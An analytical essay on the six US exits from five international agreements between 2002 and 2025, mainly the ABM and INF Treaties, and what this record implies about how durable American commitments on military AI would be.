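# United States withdrawals from arms control and international agreements, 2002–2025, and what they imply for American commitments on AI

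## The five agreements and the terms needed to compare them

Between 2002 and 2025, the United States left, or gave notice of leaving, five major international agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defenses against each other's long-range missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Under the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. The Paris Agreement, also of 2015, requires its parties to set national climate targets and report on them. The United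 States left the Paris Agreement twice, which brings the total to six exits.

Rival governments now have a practical reason to study this record, because they need to judge how long an American promise to limit something in artificial intelligence would hold. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account that the two agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent's wording shifted within a single interview from "any military decisions" to only "major" military operations. Earlier that month, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he had also spoken of a new dialogue in which the two governments would share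 methods of testing AI and open a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. A Chinese official weighing either arrangement has to judge both whether Trump means it and whether it would last beyond his term, which ends in January 2029, because military AI will keep developing after that.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists speak of a commitment problem when a promise is hard to believe because whoever made it may later gain by breaking it. For example, a landlord might promise a tenant that the rent will stay the same for two years if the tenant repaints the apartment. The paint costs $1,000, which the tenant would willingly spend for two years in a nicer apartment at the same rent. But once the apartment is painted, the landlord could rent it to someone else for $100 a month more, or sell the building to someone who never made the promise. The tenant foresees this and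 does not paint, so both end up worse off, even if the landlord was sincere. A written lease would solve the problem because a court would enforce it, but governments have no such court for most of what they promise one another.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They define a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the promiser will uphold, and they describe two obstacles to making one. In what they call a power shift, the promiser comes to gain more from breaking its word. A penalty that looks heavy today, such as damage to the country's reputation, may seem trivial to a government that AI has made dominant. In a type shift, the people in charge or their aims change, so even good evidence of what one administration wants is poor evidence about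 the next. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the first obstacle is speculative, since nobody knows whether AI can deliver that kind of dominance. The second requires no new technology and can result from an ordinary election.

They also point out, in the promiser's favor, that a rival may need a promise to last only until the strategic situation changes, for instance until the rival has caught up. It therefore makes sense to speak of a commitment's durability, meaning how likely it is to be kept for a stated length of time. If a promise had a 90 percent chance of surviving two years and a 30 percent chance of surviving ten, a government could reasonably rely on it to join a scheme for sharing incident reports, but would be rash to give up a weapons program.

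### Who has to consent

American law recognizes several kinds of international commitment, which differ in how many people must agree before the country is committed. International lawyers call any binding agreement between states a treaty, but in American usage the term covers only agreements that the executive branch negotiates, two thirds of the voting senators approve, and the president then ratifies (Mulligan, 2023, *International Law and Agreements*, written for the US Congress). Senators can attach conditions to their approval, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty.

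An executive agreement binds the United States under international law just as a treaty does, but the president can join it without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Mulligan cites commentators who estimate that more than 90 percent of US international agreements are executive agreements. Who else must consent depends on the source of the president's authority. If the source is a statute, majorities in both houses of Congress have agreed, as they did for the North American Free Trade Agreement. If it is an earlier treaty, the Senate has already approved that treaty. If it is the Constitution alone, the president needs no one else's consent, as with the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. The Obama administration treated the Paris Agreement as an executive agreement, arguing in part that existing law already gave it the power to carry the agreement out, but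 critics replied that the Senate should have voted on it.

A political commitment is not legally binding, though a government that drops one may face diplomatic consequences. Presidents claim the right to make such commitments alone. Congress has disputed how far that right extends, especially where American forces are involved, but has never passed a general law against the practice. The Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment. In a letter to a member of Congress, which Lawfare printed in part, the State Department wrote that the deal was "not a treaty or an executive agreement" and that it was not a signed document.

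Most arms control agreements have gone through the Senate, partly because senators have insisted on it. Mulligan notes that when senators approved several arms treaties, they declared that they would consider any agreement limiting American forces "in a militarily significant manner" only as a treaty. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed on the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, but he mentioned neither a signed text nor a Senate vote, so its legal form is much closer to a political commitment than to a treaty.

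### Withdrawal, breach, suspension and expiry

Withdrawal is a state's announced departure from an agreement, usually under a clause that permits it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017), a state may lawfully leave a binding agreement under the agreement's own terms or with the consent of all the parties. If an agreement has no withdrawal clause but implies a right to leave, international law requires twelve months' notice.

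The withdrawal clauses differ in whether they require a reason and how much notice they require. The ABM Treaty had unlimited duration, but either party could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had put its "supreme interests" at risk. Lawyers call this a supreme-interests clause. The withdrawing party had to say what the events were and then wait six months, known as the notice period, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*. A party to the Paris Agreement can withdraw without giving a reason, on one year's notice, once the agreement has been in force for that party for three years.

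A state breaches an agreement by breaking its rules while still bound by them, so withdrawing as the text allows is not a breach. This matters for judging the American record because the United States used a withdrawal clause in five of its six exits. The sixth, from the Iran deal, didn't require one if the deal was only a political commitment. However, a serious breach by one party can give another the right to leave or to stop meeting its own obligations.

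Suspension means that a country stops performing its obligations while the agreement remains formally in force. The INF Treaty shows how this differs from withdrawal. On February 2, 2019, the United States suspended its obligations under the treaty and gave six months' notice that it would leave. The White House (2019) said that Russia could still save the treaty by destroying the missiles that violated it. The United States remained a party until August, although it had stopped carrying out the treaty in February.

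Expiry is the end of an agreement on a date fixed in its text. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union made a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive nuclear weapons as a stopgap while they negotiated something permanent. New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, was originally due to expire in February 2021. *Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal* (Bugos, 2019) gave that date as the next deadline for nuclear arms control. When an agreement expires, nobody has left it, and a rival learns little about whether the parties would have stayed.

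### The six exits

The legal countdown to a withdrawal starts with formal notice, which comes after the speech that news reports often use to date the exit. Trump announced the first departure from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but the agreement's terms did not allow formal notice until November 4, 2019 (*United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, 2020). The United Nations (2019) confirmed that the exit would take effect a year after that, more than three years after the speech. Trump's memorandum on the Iran deal, the White House's *Ceasing United States Participation in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, ended American participation immediately, on May 8, 2018, and gave officials at most 180 days to bring the sanctions back.

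The official reasons also differ in kind. President George W. Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, argued that the Soviet Union was gone and that the treaty stood in the way of defenses against terrorists and "rogue states." Defense Secretary Mark Esper (2019), in *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty*, attributed that withdrawal to years of Russian violations. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*, reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also cited Russian noncompliance as the reason for leaving Open Skies. The case against the Paris Agreement was economic. Before the first exit, Pompeo called the agreement a burden on American business, and Schonhardt (2026), in *So long, Paris*, quotes Trump calling it a "rip off."

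| Agreement | Legal form | President who joined | President who left | Notice | Effect | Official reason | Did the US return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Treaty | Nixon | George W. Bush | Dec. 13, 2001 | June 13, 2002 | Blocked defenses against new threats | No |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | Obama | Trump | None required; announced May 8, 2018 | May 8, 2018 | Flaws in the deal; Iran's conduct | No |
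| INF Treaty | Treaty | Reagan | Trump | Feb. 2, 2019 | Aug. 2, 2019 | Russian violation | No |
| Open Skies Treaty | Treaty | George H. W. Bush (signed) | Trump | May 22, 2020 | Nov. 22, 2020 | Russian violations | No |
| Paris Agreement, first exit | Executive agreement | Obama | Trump | Nov. 4, 2019 | Nov. 4, 2020 | Burden on US business | Yes, in 2021 |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | Executive agreement | Biden | Trump | Jan. 27, 2025 | Jan. 27, 2026 | A "rip off," in Trump's words | No |

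Official documents give the dates that are easiest to get wrong. Bush's *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2002) marked the end of the ABM Treaty's notice period, six months to the day after he gave notice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020) gives the notice and withdrawal dates for that treaty. Trump announced the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on January 20, 2025, but the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025) dates the formal notice to January 27, 2025, and the withdrawal's effect to January 27, 2026.

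The three treaties lasted much longer than the other agreements. The ABM Treaty was in force for almost 30 years, the INF Treaty for more than 30, and Open Skies for nearly 19. The United States carried out its side of the Iran deal for a little over two years, and its two periods in the Paris Agreement lasted about four and five years. This pattern fits a warning in *American Reliability* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2018), written the week Trump left the Iran deal, that any bargain North Korea struck with him outside the treaty process would last only as long as his presidency. The difference should not be attributed to legal form alone, because the treaties also dated from the Cold War and its immediate aftermath and dealt with a different rival and different subjects. Presidents also left all three treaties even though two thirds of the voting senators had approved each one.

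### What a list of exits leaves out

These six withdrawals are a selection, chosen for their importance. In October 2018 alone the Trump administration announced four, including the one from the INF Treaty. *Trump Administration Announces Withdrawal from Four International Agreements* (2019) also covers the other three agreements: a 1955 treaty of friendship with Iran, a protocol on settling disputes over diplomatic relations at the International Court of Justice, and the Universal Postal Union, which the United States had belonged to since 1875. The United States stayed in the postal union after the other members agreed to new rates. The same administration announced departures from UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and culture, and from the UN Human Rights Council. Trump moved to leave the World Health Organization in 2020, Biden reversed the decision, and Trump ordered a second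 withdrawal in 2025. The withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, falls just outside the period. The United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) dates the American notice to February 27, 2026, with effect a year later.

The five agreements also exclude those that the United States signed but never ratified, because it never became a party to them and so did not withdraw. The United States signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, but the Trump administration declined to seek its ratification. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate voted it down in 1999. A government that made concessions to get an American signature may still feel much the same loss as it would after a withdrawal.

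Even a complete list of exits could not show how reliable a state is. It would leave out the agreements that the state joined and kept. The Senate approved six new treaties between January 2017 and November 2018, while Trump was withdrawing from other agreements. A list of exits would also make a government that stays in an agreement and cheats look more reliable than it is. A list of withdrawals from the INF Treaty would include the United States but not Russia, although NATO held that Russia had violated the treaty and the United States had not.

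## Leaving because circumstances changed: the ABM Treaty

When George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty, he argued that the world had changed since 1972 and the treaty no longer suited it. He did not accuse Russia of breaking it. A government can say this about almost any old agreement, so its rivals need some way to tell a real reason from an excuse.

### What the treaty limited, and why

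The 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building a nationwide missile defense or laying the groundwork for one. Each could defend two small areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each area. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area per country. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, and the United States chose its silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The treaty also banned even developing or testing defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and neither side could give missile defenses to other countries.

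Limiting missile defenses can make rivals safer, because a shield can make striking first more attractive. Suppose that two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and that a surprise attack by one would destroy 900 of the other's. A shield that can stop 100 missiles is nearly useless against an attack by all 1,000, but it could stop the 100 that survived a surprise attack. A government with such a shield might therefore hope to strike first and escape retaliation. Its rival would be tempted to fire before losing its missiles in a crisis, and would otherwise build more missiles to make sure that enough got through. Clinton defended the treaty on these grounds as late as September 2000, in *Remarks by President Bill Clinton On National Missile Defense*, because the United States and Russia could still devastate each other.

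### The supreme-interests clause

Article XV, the treaty's supreme-interests clause, let a party withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had occurred. The party had to give the other side its reasons and six months' notice, but it did not have to persuade the other side or a court. In December 2001 Senator Joseph Biden doubted that the threats the Bush administration cited met the standard. He conceded that this would make a "nice legal argument" with little prospect of stopping the president, as Boese reported in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*.

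International law also has a general doctrine of changed circumstances, which is much harder to satisfy. Under Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties must not have foreseen the change. The change must also undo an essential basis of their consent and radically transform their remaining obligations. Bush did not need this doctrine because Article XV gave him an easier way to withdraw.

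The ABM Treaty also let the parties adapt it without leaving. Either side could propose amendments, the two sides were to review the treaty every five years, and a joint commission could consider changes in the strategic situation.

### From the 1999 act to the withdrawal

Congress put the country on course to conflict with the treaty two years before the September 11 attacks. The *National Missile Defense Act of 1999* made it American policy to deploy a defense of the national territory against "limited" missile attack as soon as the technology allowed. In each chamber, a Republican and a Democrat sponsored the legislation, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. The Senate passed its version 97–3 (Los Angeles Times, *Senate OKs Plans for Missile Defense*), and the final House vote was 345–71 (Voteview, *106th Congress > House > Vote 143*, 1999).

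These margins overstate the depth of agreement. Clinton had strongly opposed the original bill. In *Statement on National Missile Defense Legislation* (1999), he credited two Senate amendments with changing it significantly. One made any deployment depend on the annual budget process, and the other recorded the Senate's support for further negotiated cuts in nuclear arms. In *Statement on Signing the National Missile Defense Act of 1999*, Clinton insisted that the decision to deploy had not yet been made. The Heritage Foundation accused him of trying to nullify the law by decree.

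In September 2000 Clinton left the decision on whether to deploy a national missile defense to his successor. The planned system, based in Alaska, would have covered all 50 states, so the United States would have had to amend the treaty or leave it. Two of the first three interception tests had failed, and 16 more were planned. Clinton also wanted time to win over Russia and the NATO allies. He said China might respond by greatly expanding its arsenal, which would affect India and then Pakistan.

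As a candidate in September 1999, Bush said he would offer Russia amendments to the treaty and leave it if Russia refused them. He gave notice on December 13, 2001. The diplomatic note, which the Arms Control Association reprinted, cited two changes. First, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and American relations with Russia had become cooperative. Second, "a number of state and non-state entities" had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and several states were developing long-range missiles. The note called this "a direct threat to the territory and security of the United States." The end of the Cold War made the treaty seem less worth keeping, but only the second change could satisfy Article XV, since a friendlier Russia did not endanger America's supreme interests.

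The note also alluded to September 11 as proof that some of these enemies would attack. But the hijackers used airliners, which a missile defense would not have stopped. Boese reports that Biden and Carl Levin, another senior Democratic senator, cited the Joint Chiefs of Staff's judgment that a long-range missile attack was the "least likely" threat to the country.

The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002, despite a lawsuit by 31 members of the House. Two days later, officials broke ground on interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska. *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese, 2002) notes that the treaty would have permitted the site if it were strictly for testing.

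### Russia's response in 2001 and 2002

President Vladimir Putin's first response was mild. In a statement that Lavrov (2001) sent to the United Nations in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said that it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to get its missiles past a defense. The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) welcomed the statement and agreed that Russia faced no threat. But the chief of Russia's General Staff, Anatoly Kvashnin, warned of a new spiral in the arms race, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US arms move could spark political fallout for Putin*. Boese attributes Moscow's restraint to Putin's desire for closer ties with the West and Russian officials' doubts that the United States would have a working national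 missile defense anytime soon.

The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. The 1993 agreement would have capped each side at 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based long-range missiles with several warheads. The declaration was largely symbolic, as Boese (2002) explains in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*. START II had never entered into force, partly because Russia had made its ratification conditional on American approval of a 1997 package clarifying the ABM Treaty. But losing the missile ban mattered, and the next treaty did not replace it.

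That next treaty was the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or Moscow Treaty, which Bush and Putin signed on May 24, 2002. It limited each side to at most 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. The treaty put the cuts in legal form, as Putin had asked the previous December, but it was easier to leave than the ABM Treaty. Its text, published in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2002), allowed either party to withdraw on three months' notice without citing any extraordinary event.

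### Do Russia's new weapons answer the withdrawal?

By 2018 Putin described the withdrawal very differently. In his March address to parliament, which RFE/RL annotated in *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech* (2018), he presented new weapons as Russia's response to the American withdrawal and the defenses that followed. They included Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile; Avangard, a glider that maneuvers toward its target at more than 20 times the speed of sound; Kinzhal, a missile launched from aircraft; a nuclear-powered cruise missile; and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Putin denied that the weapons were left over from the Soviet Union.

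Avangard's history undercuts that denial. Its designer, Gerbert Yefremov, told the Russian state news agency TASS that work began in 1985 in response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The ABM Treaty was then in force and remained so for another 17 years. However, the trade publication Air Recognition reports that the original project stopped in 1991 and that active work resumed in the early 2000s. This timing is consistent with the withdrawal having revived the program, but not with the stronger claim in TASS's *Work on Avangard complex comparable to USSR nuclear project* that the withdrawal forced Russia to start developing hypersonic weapons.

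Missile defense is a more plausible motive for some of the other weapons than for others. It is plausible for the cruise missile and the drone, which avoid the high, arching paths along which American interceptors hit their targets. Sarmat replaces an old Soviet missile that Russia would have had to replace anyway. But START II would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, so its collapse removed a possible obstacle to Sarmat. Kinzhal has a range of about 2,000 kilometers and would be useful in a European war whether or not the United States could defend its own territory.

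On this evidence, American missile defense probably gave Russia a reason to revive some old weapon designs and fund new ones. It is much less clear that keeping the treaty would have prevented this. If the two governments had amended the treaty to permit a limited nationwide defense, Russian planners would still have worried that the defense might grow.

### Changed circumstances or a stronger position?

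Defenders of the withdrawal say that a bargain between two hostile superpowers no longer made sense once the Soviet Union was gone and the main danger came from countries outside the treaty. Critics say that the United States dropped a limit once it was strong enough to gain from doing so, an incentive that could also undermine a limit on AI. Many American analysts doubted in 2001 that Russia could afford the build-up it was threatening, according to Russian Life. Putin said in 2018 that Washington had thought his country too weak to be worth consulting. A government with either motive would have left, so the withdrawal alone cannot show which one the United States had.

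How the United States negotiated is better evidence. If new threats were the only problem, an amendment permitting a limited defense should have been enough. Russia had resisted such an amendment during the Clinton administration, but Putin said in December 2001 that he had been ready to modify the treaty and that the Americans would discuss only how to leave it together. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the United States had made a number of proposals, but acknowledged that it had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a way to "withdraw together." This favors the critics, although Russia might not have accepted an amendment broad enough to cover defenses at sea or in space.

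Congress and Bush had both committed themselves to missile defense by 1999, so September 11 cannot have been the original reason for building it. But this timing weakens the defenders' case less than it first appears to, because the reason in 1999 was already fear of missiles from countries such as North Korea. The treaty was also a practical obstacle. Senator Jack Reed argued that the technologies it ruled out were years away, yet the Pentagon planned to try a sea-based radar against long-range targets that August.

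The missile defenses the United States built after withdrawing support the defenders' argument, at least for the first two decades. By 2017 it had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. The treaty had allowed 100, though only at a single site and not to protect the whole country. Russia could deploy 1,550 strategic warheads under New START, so the interceptors offered little protection against Russia but plausible protection against North Korea.

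American leaders publicly justified the ABM Treaty as a way to keep deterrence stable. But *Has the United States Abandoned Arms Control?* (Rovner 2020) cites research finding that Cold War administrations also used arms control to put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. If they valued the treaty partly for that reason, the United States may have left it on much the same principle as it joined.

The best explanation combines the missile threat with American strength relative to Russia. The threat was real and growing, which explains why the United States wanted a defense. Its strength relative to Russia helps explain why the United States left the treaty instead of settling for an amendment.

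### The predictions and what followed

Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote in June 2002 that the withdrawal would not cause an arms race with Russia, in an article reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002). He was right for a long time about the number of weapons. Both countries cut their deployed arsenals, and both were within New START's limits in 2020, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. But he did not foresee that Russia would compete by developing new kinds of weapons.

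The defenders of withdrawal were also right about North Korea. In 2001, Putin dismissed the idea that rogue states or terrorists were ever likely to have strategic missiles. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, though no terrorist group has acquired one.

The Arms Control Association (2001) warned that withdrawing could damage long-term relations with Russia and China, while Bush expected a closer partnership with Moscow. Relations with Russia eventually collapsed, but the war in Ukraine and much else contributed, so the collapse is weak evidence about the effect of leaving the treaty. The United States and Russia also failed to cooperate on missile defense, and each blamed the other.

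China is the hardest case to judge. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton NMD Decision Welcomed Abroad, Reactions at Home Are Mixed* says American intelligence agencies reportedly cautioned in 2000 that Beijing might speed up its nuclear modernization if the United States deployed a defense. Secretary of State Colin Powell dismissed fears of an arms race. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 by mid-2024. More warheads are an obvious way to overcome a defense, but most of this growth came nearly two decades after the withdrawal, and China had other reasons to want a larger arsenal.

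Powell had also said that American defenses were aimed at "irresponsible" rogue states, not at Moscow or Beijing. Later governments did not keep to that. In December 2016 Congress amended the *National Missile Defense Act of 1999* to remove the word "limited." In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against attacks by major powers as well as rogue states, including interceptors in space. That May he said the system, now called Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and be working before his term ended. The ABM Treaty would have prohibited the system, but Russia has had no right to object under it since June 2002, and China was never a party.

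## Leaving because the other side broke the agreement: the INF Treaty

Unlike Bush in 2001, Trump could point to a breach by the other side when he left the INF Treaty in 2019. NATO's members unanimously agreed that Russia had violated the treaty. Such an exit should worry a rival less, because a government that keeps its promises has little to fear from a partner that leaves only when the other side cheats. But some American officials had wanted to leave anyway, partly to build missiles to counter China, which the treaty did not bind.

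### What the treaty banned

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads and a range of 4,000 kilometers. It could reach most NATO members but not the United States or Canada, so some European leaders wondered whether an American president would risk New York to defend Bonn. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. President Reagan proposed in 1981 to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union gave up its own intermediate-range missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev essentially accepted in 1987, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

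The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned nuclear and conventional missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, except those on ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The ban on new missiles had no end date.

Earlier agreements had relied almost entirely on satellites and other remote sensors to catch cheating. Under the INF Treaty, each side gave the other detailed data on its missiles, and inspectors visited the places where missiles were deployed, stored, repaired and tested. Each side could also keep a constant watch outside one of the other's assembly plants. But these inspections ended in May 2001. Daniel Coats, Trump's director of national intelligence, later said that Russia had begun secretly developing a banned missile "probably by the mid-2000s." Inspectors might have missed it even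 if they had stayed, because they had no right to visit sites the treaty did not list.

### The 9M729

In Coats's account, Russia used an exception for testing to develop a missile that violated the treaty. The treaty let both countries develop long-range cruise missiles for ships and aircraft and test them on land from a fixed launcher used only for tests. Russia first flew the 9M729 cruise missile well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Neither flight looked like a violation by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile that could exceed the limit and be fired from a mobile launcher on land.

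This helps explain why the United States took so long to accuse Russia. The tests began in 2008, but Rose Gottemoeller, who led the talks with Russia for the State Department, testified that the United States learned only later that the missile was ground-launched. The Obama administration raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014. Some members of Congress suspected the administration of withholding the news to protect New START. By early 2017 Russia had begun to deploy the missile.

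Russia always denied the violation, but its denials changed. It first complained that the United States had not given enough detail to support the charge. After the Trump administration named the 9M729 in November 2017, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said it had flown less than 480 kilometers in a test at maximum range. In January 2019, Russian officers showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. American and NATO officials stayed away because seeing the canister could not establish the missile's range.

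The United States never published the flight data, so outsiders cannot check its finding. The best substitute is the judgment of the NATO allies, whom American officials briefed repeatedly. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment." On December 4 the allies' foreign ministers declared that the 9M729 violated the treaty. Many of their governments wanted to keep the treaty and had reason to resist that conclusion, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence.

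Moscow also accused Washington of cheating. It objected to the target rockets the United States used to test missile defenses, to American armed drones, and to the launchers at a missile-defense site in Romania. The first two complaints are weak, because the rockets never carried weapons and a drone, unlike a cruise missile, returns to base after an attack. The complaint about Romania is more substantial, because the site uses a version of the Mk-41 launcher, from which American ships can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. American officials replied that the land version lacked the software and equipment to do this. But the treaty did not require any visible difference between the two versions, so Russia had no easy way to confirm the claim.

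### From the announcement to the exit

Trump announced on October 20, 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, and European diplomats spent the following weeks trying to prevent the withdrawal. On December 4, Secretary of State Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. If it did not, the United States would suspend its obligations and start the six-month notice period. Pompeo said the European allies approved of the extra time.

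The two governments met in Geneva on January 15, 2019. Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and show that its range was legal if the United States would show that the Romanian launchers could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's senior arms control official, argued that an inspection could not confirm the missile's range. Her objection was reasonable, because a cruise missile's range depends on its fuel, weight and flight path, and Russia could have arranged a short flight that proved nothing. But the refusal meant Russia could save the treaty only by effectively admitting guilt after five years of denial.

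On February 2 the United States suspended its obligations and gave notice of withdrawal. Putin suspended Russia's participation the same day, and the treaty ended on August 2. Pompeo had justified the suspension by citing Russia's breach. *Trump Administration Announces Withdrawal from Four International Agreements* notes that Article 60 of the Vienna Convention regulates suspension on that ground. The treaty provided for withdrawal in a supreme-interests clause much like the ABM Treaty's.

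NATO declared on February 1 that Russia would bear "sole responsibility" for the treaty's end, but the allies were less enthusiastic about the exit than this suggests. French President Emmanuel Macron had told Trump that the treaty was important to Europe's security. In June, NATO's defense ministers said the alliance did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Rice University's Baker Institute described the European Union's response as ambiguous at best.

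### China, which had never joined

When he announced the exit, Trump also cited China. Since the mid-1990s China had built a large force of the kind of missile the United States and Russia had given up, which it could use against American ships and bases in East Asia. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate in 2017 that 90 percent of China's missiles were of the banned type, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *PACOM Boss Says INF Treaty is Outdated*. The next year he told a House committee that the treaty would ban "over 90 percent" of China's ground-based missiles, Asia Times reported. The National Interest's *China's Missiles Are a Dumb Reason for America to Quit the INF* quotes a higher estimate of about 95 percent of more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, from a commission that advises Congress on China.

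John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, gave a much lower figure in an October 2018 interview published by the Russian news agency Interfax (2018). He estimated that between a third and a half of China's "ballistic missile capability" would violate the treaty. This is hard to reconcile with the commission's figure. If 95 percent of some 2,000 missiles were of the banned kind, only about 100 were not. Bolton's estimate implies that at least half of China's ballistic missiles would have been allowed, so China would have had no more than about 200 ballistic missiles in total. Bolton may have been counting something other than individual missiles. By either estimate, the treaty would have banned a large part of China's force.

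The United States did not necessarily need the same weapons. Supporters of leaving argued that American air bases in the region were vulnerable and that the Navy's ships already had too many other jobs. Critics answered that missiles on ships and aircraft could cover the same targets without breaking the treaty. Gregory Kulacki, quoted in The National Interest, added that the American nuclear arsenal was more than ten times the size of China's. Land-based missiles would also need bases, and no ally had agreed to host them when the treaty ended.

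China declined to join the treaty but opposed the American withdrawal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Missile Program and Potential U.S. Withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2019) interprets this as a tacit admission that the treaty benefited China. Russia, too, objected that the treaty did not bind other countries. Its defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart in 2007 that Moscow wanted to leave so that it could deploy missiles banned by the treaty against Iran, Pakistan and China. Later that year, the United States and Russia jointly proposed opening the treaty to other countries, but none joined.

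Both countries could therefore argue for leaving on the grounds that circumstances had changed, as Bush had with the ABM Treaty. Russia could have invoked the supreme-interests clause and left lawfully. Instead, it stayed and built the missile in secret, possibly to delay an American response until the weapon was ready.

### Would Washington have stayed if Russia had complied?

An exit is reciprocal if the departing government would have stayed had the other side complied. If it would have left anyway and used the breach as an excuse, the exit shows unreliability. If the United States leaves only the agreements that others break, complying is a good way for a rival to hold it to its promises. If it leaves regardless, the rival gains nothing by complying and may as well cheat first.

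Staying in an agreement that the other side has broken also does harm. Jim Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, warned in 2017 that the United States could erode the foundations of all arms control agreements, present and future, if it let the violation stand. Other countries may trust a country more if it never leaves an agreement, but they can also cheat it more easily.

Much of the record before October 2018 suggests that Russian compliance would have kept the United States in the treaty. Obama stayed in it for the rest of his presidency after declaring that Russia had violated it. AsiaNews' *China's military development also behind Trump's decision on missiles* reports that European leaders had pressed him to stay. The United States called two meetings of the treaty's commission for settling disputes, one under Obama and one under Trump. In December 2017, after a year-long review,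 the Trump administration announced sanctions connected with the Russian missile and research on an American equivalent. It promised to drop both if Russia complied. Thomas Shannon, a senior State Department official, told a Russian newspaper that the administration valued the treaty as "a pillar of international security and stability." The United States had no banned missile ready to deploy, whereas Russia had been working on one for more than a decade.

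The best evidence that the United States had other reasons to leave comes from Bolton. In 2014 he and the law professor John Yoo published "An Obsolete Nuclear Treaty Even Before Russia Cheated," which urged Washington to treat the breach as "an opportunity to withdraw." Trump appointed Bolton national security adviser in 2018 and announced the exit that October. Three days later in Moscow, Bolton called the treaty "outmoded," according to Arms Control Today's *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty*. The magazine also said it was unclear how much of the December 2017 strategy the administration had carried out, or whether it had ever offered Russia a diplomatic solution.

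The order of events also suggests that Russian compliance was not the administration's main goal. An administration that mainly wanted compliance would normally have issued its ultimatum first and announced its departure only if that failed. Trump announced the departure first, and Pompeo issued the ultimatum six weeks later. In March 2019, during the notice period, the Pentagon scheduled a test of a new ground-launched cruise missile for August and of a ballistic missile for November. The scheduled tests are weaker evidence, because any government would prepare for the treaty's end after Russia had refused to destroy its missiles.

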